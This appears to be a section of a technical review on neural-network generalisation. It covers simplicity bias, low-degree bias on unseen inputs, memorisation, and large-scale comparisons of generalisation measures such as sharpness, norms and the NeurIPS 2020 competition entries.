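A network can also ignore a reliable complex feature in favour of a less reliable simple one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data with two classes and 50 features. The sign of one feature gave the class in 90% of the examples. In the other 10%, that feature was close to zero and carried no information. A rule that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, since guessing gets half of the other 10% right. Each of the other 49 features was enough to classify every example correctly, but this took a more complex rule because the two classes alternated in seven bands along the feature's values.

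The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes and searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. When they shuffled the simple feature among the test examples, accuracy fell to 50%, while shuffling the other 49 features had no effect. When they removed the simple feature from the data, the networks reached 100% test accuracy, which shows that they could use the complex features.

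Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks must have memorised most of the examples on which the simple feature failed. Relying on the simple feature therefore raised the test error and produced a gap of about 5 points between training and test accuracy.

The result also applies to interaction order, since only the high-order features generalise perfectly in this task. The researchers applied a random rotation to the data before training, so each feature became a weighted sum of all 50 inputs. The simple rule only needs to add up the weighted inputs, which takes interactions of order 1, but recognising alternating bands along such a sum takes interactions between many inputs.

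Shah and colleagues also joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck in the other. Four standard image classifiers, trained on 50,000 such pairs, reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. Yet one of these classifiers, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

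These results are also a problem for the view based on margins. A network that used all the features would separate the classes by a much wider margin than one that used only the simplest. For a simplified version of the task, Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer still relies almost exclusively on the simple feature, even if the margin along it is far smaller than along the complex one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined this bias rigorously and established it more thoroughly for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

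The joined images were designed to expose the problem, but a preference for simplicity may also do harm without a misleading cue. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can put some groups at a disadvantage even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

The joined images don't indicate which cue will stay valid. If the test had shuffled the photographs, relying on the digits would have been right. In 2025 Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with all ten classes and a small network. With ReLUs, the network relied on the digits and was no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. A different nonlinear step shifted it towards the photographs, but the researchers needed extra labelled images in which only the photograph predicted the class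 to find that step. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

### Unseen regions of the input

When training data leave out a whole region of possible inputs, many functions fit the data equally well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that several kinds of network learn the one of lowest degree, meaning the one with the least squared weight at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on.

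In one experiment, the inputs were 15 variables, each +1 or −1, and the target was

*x*₁*x*₂ − 1.25*x*₂*x*₃ + 1.5*x*₁*x*₃.

The researchers trained transformers on all 16,384 inputs for which *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ = 1, which is half of the possible inputs. On these inputs *x*₁*x*₂ equals *x*₃, *x*₂*x*₃ equals *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₃ equals *x*₂. The function

*x*₃ − 1.25*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂

therefore fits the data equally well. In the average of ten runs, the transformers learned something very close to this second function, with almost no weight on the products.

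On the other half of the inputs, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is −1, so *x*₁*x*₂ equals −*x*₃, and likewise for the other pairs. The two functions therefore have opposite values there. A network that has learned the second function gets the sign wrong on every unseen input, and its mean squared error is 19.25, four times that of always predicting 0. If the second function had been the target, the training data would have been identical and the same network would have been right on every unseen input.

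Abbe and colleagues prove that random features models, which train only the last layer of a wide network, also learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data when there are many inputs and the activation function is suitable. With *d* inputs, a product of *k* variables appears in the random features with a strength of only about *d*^(−*k*/2). To give that product a fixed coefficient in the output, the trained weights must have a squared length that grows like *d*^*k*. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so it avoids high-degree terms when lower-degree ones are enough. This bias towards low degree is weaker for ReLUs, and it was weaker in fully connected networks with several layers. Very large learning rates can also weaken it.

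The harm is easy to calculate when the target is a weighted sum of the inputs and one variable never changes during training. Suppose that variable is always +1 and has weight *c* in the target. The linear networks that Abbe and colleagues analysed treat its contribution as a constant. When the variable is −1, the true contribution is −*c* but the network still adds *c*, so the squared error is 4*c*². If the variable is irrelevant, *c* is 0 and ignoring it causes no error. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that whenever the target depends on variables that never changed in training, the lowest-degree solution differs from the target.

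This preference also explains why networks have trouble with parity on longer problems. Suppose a network learns the parity of 15 variables from inputs in which at most six are −1. A function of degree 6 fits all of these inputs, but its mean squared error over all possible inputs is above 9 million because it takes very large values outside the training region. In experiments with a fully connected network, the weight on the full parity shrank as the researchers lowered the maximum number of −1s from 15 to 6. Abbe and colleagues also use this preference to teach networks a high-degree product more efficiently, by starting with inputs that contain few −1s and gradually allowing more.

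Another of their experiments tests whether low degree or a short description better predicts what a network learns. The target took 15 variables arranged in a circle and summed the products of every three neighbours, so one short rule generates all of it. The training data left out inputs in which the first three variables were all −1. The transformers replaced the product of those three variables with seven terms of lower degree, which breaks the pattern and takes longer to describe. In this case, degree predicted what they learned better than description length did.

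### Rare examples worth memorising

We saw that networks need high-order interactions to memorise mislabelled photographs. Memorising a correctly labelled but unusual photograph can be useful, because the test data may contain others like it.

Suppose 20% of the images in a collection belong to rare kinds, each of which makes up one image in 50,000. A random training set of 50,000 images has about a 63% chance of including at least one example of any given kind. If memorising an example lets a network recognise other images of that kind that it would otherwise get wrong, memorisation raises its test accuracy by about 12.6 points.

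Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained many networks on random subsets of a training set, and measured how much an example was memorised by how much more likely networks were to classify it correctly when their subset included it. Networks trained without the memorised examples had lower test accuracy, so memorisation helped generalisation somewhat.

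Their method concerns examples rather than features and does not measure order, but it adds a reason why transfer rates can miss useful interactions. In the illustration above, a second training set of 50,000 images would have a 37% chance of containing no example of a given rare kind, in which case the second network could not learn to recognise that kind.

### Is the usual simplicity bias the best one?

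Teney and colleagues (2025) test more than 20 datasets to see whether a preference for simple functions suits them. They represent the network's nonlinear step as a curve made of straight lines joining about 50 points. They train a network with this curve on part of the training data, measure its loss on another part, and adjust the curve to reduce that loss. They repeat this many times with new starting weights, so that the curve improves generalisation rather than the fit of one network. They measure complexity by adding up all the rises and falls in the network's output along straight lines between training inputs.

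The fitted curves were hardly better than ReLUs on any of four standard image classification datasets. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant very similar to the GELU, a widely used activation function. The preference for simplicity therefore seems close to optimal for these tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that the role of this preference can differ between kinds of image task, and proposes a frequency-based measure to study this.

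The result changed when the researchers had the network return the number of the class, such as 7 for a trainer in FashionMNIST, instead of a score for each class. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated things, so the output has to change abruptly between similar inputs. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for networks with four hidden layers. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

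| Nonlinear step | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Fitted to the same data | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Fitted to CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Fitted to all four together | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

Activation curves fitted to the same data improved accuracy in every case, and in this form of the task, networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate. But the curve that suited CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST by 19 points, and a single curve for all four datasets was hardly better than the ReLU on average. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since on SVHN, networks with ReLUs and networks with fitted curves differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex.

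The researchers also tested networks on 16 tables of data, a type of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. Networks with fitted curves matched the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables and was low for some. The most accurate networks applied a separate fitted curve to each column before combining the columns. These curves can produce sharp jumps, such as a change in demand between Friday and Saturday, without interactions between columns. Teney and colleagues note that tabular data are known to require few interactions. These results therefore count against a general preference for low frequencies but are compatible with a preference for low orders.

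The researchers ran all these experiments on one laptop, using small, fully connected networks. Larger architectures may already have other ways to learn abrupt changes. Teney and colleagues accept that the usual preference for simplicity works well on average. They also suggest that it suits images so well because researchers chose today's standard components by trial and error, largely on image tasks.

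### Strength and quality of learned features

If the value of a feature depends on the task, we cannot judge it by looking at the network alone. Göring and colleagues make this point by distinguishing the strength of feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's features, from the quality of the features. They measure quality as

test error of the kernel − test error of the network,

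where the kernel is the network's own tangent kernel, whose features stay fixed.

Changes in the tangent kernel did not reliably distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled ones. The researchers also tested two other families of measures. One splits the last hidden layer's activations into components and counts how many are needed to reproduce 95% of the network's output. Strong feature learning should make this number small, but the count did not separate true from shuffled labels on either CIFAR-10 or staircase functions.

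The other family measures how far each input feature has its own direction in a layer's activations. For staircase functions with 20,000 training examples and true labels, a few features stood out in the first layer and the rest were near zero. This pattern disappeared in deeper layers, although the test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones. Rescaling the output also changed the measure considerably.

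Göring and colleagues found one measure that followed the test error closely. It measures how well the leading components of the last hidden layer reproduce the target function, rather than the network's own output. Calculating it requires knowing the target, so it can confirm that features are useful but can't identify useful features in advance.

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) uses a measure without this requirement. Rajpal and Goodman trained small recurrent networks to predict the next step of chaotic systems and summarised the learned activations with three numbers. Their measure is the information this summary carries about its own next state, minus the information the individual units carry about that state. It fell early in training and then rose, and higher values went with better predictions on new systems.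 But they generated every system from three hidden variables, so a three-number summary suited the task from the start. A network without a narrow layer that forced it to compress its input learned the training data but failed on new systems.

### The defence of the order account

Defenders of the account based on interaction order can reply that it describes a statistical tendency in typical data. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues measured networks trained on photographs and text, and did not find that high-order interactions always fail. In their 2026 experiment, about a third of the strength at order 6 transferred. Parity, modular arithmetic and images designed to mislead are unusual cases, which limit where the tendency applies but do not refute it.

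This is a fair reply, and the near-optimal results of ReLUs on image classification support it. But if high-order interactions fail to generalise because typical data contain few high-order regularities, then low order is a sign that a feature will generalise but doesn't explain why. We would need to know something about the data before using order to judge a network.

Transfer rates on tasks with a known rule could help decide between the two explanations. One could train two networks on separate samples of forms that are valid only when ten boxes are ticked, with enough valid forms in each sample for both networks to learn the rule. If high-order interactions fail only when the data lack high-order regularities, the order-10 interaction between those boxes should transfer almost completely. If its measured transfer rate were low even though both networks classified new forms correctly,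 the measurement would have to cause at least part of the decline with order.

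## Which measures predict generalisation across many networks?

Experiments on interaction order usually compare a handful of networks, whereas researchers have tested norms, margins and flatness on thousands. They train networks with different settings, calculate a measure for each one from its weights and training data, and check whether the networks with higher values have larger generalisation gaps.

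### Comparing two rankings

To calculate Kendall's rank correlation, *τ*, we go through all pairs of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

*τ* = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

*τ* is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The measure orders a fraction (1 + *τ*)/2 of the pairs of networks correctly. Suppose we train four networks, using two depths and training with and without dropout at each depth.

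| Network | Layers | Dropout | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 20 | 5 |
| B | 2 | yes | 16 | 7 |
| C | 8 | no | 12 | 1 |
| D | 8 | yes | 8 | 3 |

Of the six pairs, only A–B and C–D disagree, so *τ* is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. It is positive only because of the four agreeing pairs, which all differ in depth. If we compare only networks that differ in a single setting, *τ* is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so the average is 0. The measure and the gap both fall with depth, but more dropout raises the measure and reduces the gap.

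### Thousands of networks

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues applied both versions of the test to more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation. Augmented networks generalise better but often cannot fit their training data as closely, so a measure could do well just by detecting augmentation.

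The table shows some of the results. Sharpness is based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error exceeds 10%. Relative sharpness expresses each weight's change as a share of its size. The last row ranks the networks by their true generalisation gap after adding random errors of about 2 points.

| Measure | *τ*, all pairs | *τ*, one setting at a time | Depth only | Dropout only |
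|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| True gap with random errors | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

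Spectral complexity ordered only 28% of the pairs correctly when one setting changed at a time, which is much worse than guessing. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but higher spectral complexity, and so did networks with more dropout. These results are consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the gap can be.

The output margin also did poorly, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Stopping all networks at the same training loss removes most of the differences in their output margins, because the two are closely related. Margins at hidden layers predicted the gap well in the 2018 experiments described earlier, but those networks differed in training error.

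Relative sharpness did best, with 76% of the pairs in the right order. This is a real success for flatness, and slightly better than the true gap with random errors added. But Jiang and colleagues also scored a simple rule of thumb for each training setting, such as "more dropout, smaller gap", and these rules did better still. The dropout rule reached a *τ* of 0.97, and the average over all seven rules is 0.59. The rules depend on knowing how the network was trained, which the measures don't use, and they don't explain why a network generalises. Still, even the best measure predicted the gap less well than rules practitioners already knew.

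### The worst case

In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues looked at each measure's worst result rather than its average. They tested 24 measures derived from the 2019 list on networks that differed in learning rate, depth, width, dataset or number of training examples. For each change to a single setting, they trained ten networks with the old value and ten with the new one, using different random seeds, and compared all 100 pairs. They discarded changes whose effect on the generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

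Every measure had at least one change for which it was wrong every time. Judging measures by their worst case is harsh, since a useful theory may have a limited scope. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that theories must have a limited scope, so they also examined each setting separately.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training examples reduce the generalisation gap. Some measures based on weight size failed to predict this, mainly for small two-layer networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth occurred on CIFAR-10. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width had an effect larger than chance, so there was little to predict. The 2019 comparison did not remove changes whose effects could be due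 to chance, so some of its scores for width may reflect noise.

The results also depend on which networks a study includes. In their 2020 collection, Dziugaite and colleagues found that norms best predicted the effect of the learning rate. In the 2019 collection, however, the path norm had a *τ* of only 0.05 for the learning rate, and spectral complexity had a *τ* of −0.67. One difference between the collections is that most of the 2019 networks used dropout, while the 2020 networks did not.

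### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest to find better measures. Participants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Participants could first try their code on two collections of image classifiers. The organisers then ran it on six more collections, four of which decided the winner.

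The networks in each collection had nearly the same training accuracy, but their accuracy on new images could differ widely. In one collection of 32 networks, test accuracy ranged from 84.36% to 93.06%, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). Ranking such networks by gap is essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out. A measure therefore could not succeed by favouring networks that fit their training data badly, like model A at the beginning.

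The organisers used conditional mutual information instead of *τ*. This is how much a measure reduces our uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, when we already know some of their training settings. For example, if the two networks are equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders 80% of pairs correctly scores 28 out of 100, and one that orders 60% correctly scores 3. A measure that orders only 20% correctly also scores 28, because we could reverse its orderings to get 80% right.

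*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning method, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of activations within each class with the distance between classes. The second is how often the network misclassifies an image made by averaging two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel.

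The table compares this method with another submission from the same team, which calculates margins on mixed images. Results on the collections in the last four rows decided the winner.

| Images | Clusters × mixed images | Margins on mixed images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| SVHN | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| CINIC-10, without | 15.92 | 34.57 |
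| Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning method was better than the margin measure on three of the last four collections but on none of the first four. It scored 0 on one collection of CIFAR-10 networks and 26 on another, so success on one collection is a poor guide to success on the next, even when both use the same photographs. Margins on mixed images did far better than established measures on SVHN, where sharpness scored 15.85 and the product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 5.13.

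The runners-up tested how robust networks were to alterations of their training images. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization metric* (2021) reports that a weighted combination of alterations worked better than any single one. *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) describes another entry, which measured how labels vary across graphs of hidden activations and eventually used mixed images too.

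Counting errors on altered training images is close to making a new test set. This is useful when labelled data are scarce, but it does not show which property makes a network robust. Natekar and Sharma conclude that compact clusters of activations help networks generalise, but the rankings alone cannot establish this because compact clusters and good generalisation could have a common cause.

### Small changes in training

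Zhang and Louis argue in their 2025 position paper that a measure should also be stable under small changes in training. The path norm fails this test when the optimiser or the learning rate changes, and these are the two settings for which it had its lowest scores in 2019.

They also examined how measures respond to harder data. When they corrupted more and more labels, a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the trend of the path norm. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, rising only slightly when they switched from Adam to SGD. However, its values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, even though the test errors were very different.

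To compare measures more systematically, Zhang and Louis calculated how much each one varies between networks with almost the same test error, and subtracted the variation due to random seeds. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures all varied a lot. Measures based on the number of weights were trivially stable, because changing the learning rate does not change the number of weights. A good measure must also respond when generalisation changes.

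The bound based on the probability that a random network fits the training data performed best. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in test error as the training sets grew. However, it does not depend on the optimiser or the learning rate, so it cannot explain why one way of training works better than another.

One objection Zhang and Louis discuss is that a measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function the network learns. They agree, but say that a measure should not change when the test error and the predictions stay essentially the same. Their proof supports this by showing that different training schedules can produce identical predictions with very different weight sizes. The experiments with Adam and SGD are less conclusive, because networks with similar test errors can still make different mistakes.

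Normalised measures showed reversals too, as we saw for flatness, so they do not solve the problem. Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone who proposes a measure should report how it changes with the optimiser and learning rate, with harder data, and with further training after the training error reaches zero.

These comparisons all used image classifiers, so their results may not hold for language models. A language model trained only once on most of its text may have almost no gap between its training loss and its loss on new text. Researchers would then have to rank models by their loss on new text rather than by the gap.

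### A fair test of order

Jiang and colleagues tested measures based on capacity, norms, margins, flatness and the course of training. None of these captures interaction order, polynomial degree or the computation that features need, and Dziugaite and colleagues took their 24 measures from the same list. Göring and colleagues studied features, but they tested how strongly training changes them, not how complex they are.

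We can apply Kendall's *τ* to the networks that Deng and colleagues steered towards low or high orders. In each of the four combinations of data and architecture described earlier, the low-order network had the smallest loss gap and the high-order network the largest. Order and loss gap therefore rank all 12 pairs of networks the same way, so *τ* is 1. If we rank the networks by test error instead, using the accuracies from 2021, only four of the 12 pairs agree and *τ* is −0.33. Order thus appears to predict the loss gap perfectly but to be a misleading predictor of test error. A fair test would also compare networks with similar training loss, and the low-order networks had a higher training loss than the others.

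The networks from the 2020 competition are public and would be a good starting point. For each network, one could calculate the average order of its interactions, weighted by strength, on 100 training images. If each image is divided into ten blocks, this takes 102,400 runs of the network, about as many as two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The blocks, the baseline and the threshold for salient interactions would have to be chosen in advance and be the same for all networks.

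The measure must not use test data, because anyone who has the test images and their labels can measure the test error directly. This rules out the transfer rate, which requires training a second network on the test images.

Training loss and confidence should also be the same for all networks. If a network classifies every training image correctly, dividing its scores by a suitable constant can bring its training loss to a chosen value, such as 0.01, without changing any answer. A study would rescale the scores this way before calculating the interactions, then rank the networks' generalisation by how many test images they get wrong, so that differences in confidence don't affect the ranking.

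The networks should differ in one setting at a time, with several random seeds for each, and the results should include the worst setting as well as the average. The main comparison should exclude networks trained on corrupted labels. Corrupted labels increase both the order of interactions and the test error, so including them would make it easy for order to predict test error.

Degree could be included without extra computation, because the same 1,024 masked scores determine the Fourier expansion. The complexity score of Fel and colleagues needs more care, because it depends on the number of layers. If a feature has a variance of 1 and is fully readable from the second layer onwards but not at all before, its complexity is 0.25 in a network with four layers and 0.125 in one with eight. Deeper networks would therefore appear to have simpler features. Since deeper networks also had smaller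 generalisation gaps in 2019, the score could predict those gaps merely because it reflects depth.

Order would have to predict generalisation about as well as relative sharpness, which reached 0.52 in the 2019 comparison, and ideally improve on predictions made from sharpness alone. The test should also include tasks whose correct rule is of high order, such as the form with ten boxes. If low order helps whatever the task, it should predict low test error on these tasks too, but if it only suits ordinary photographs, *τ* should fall to zero or below.
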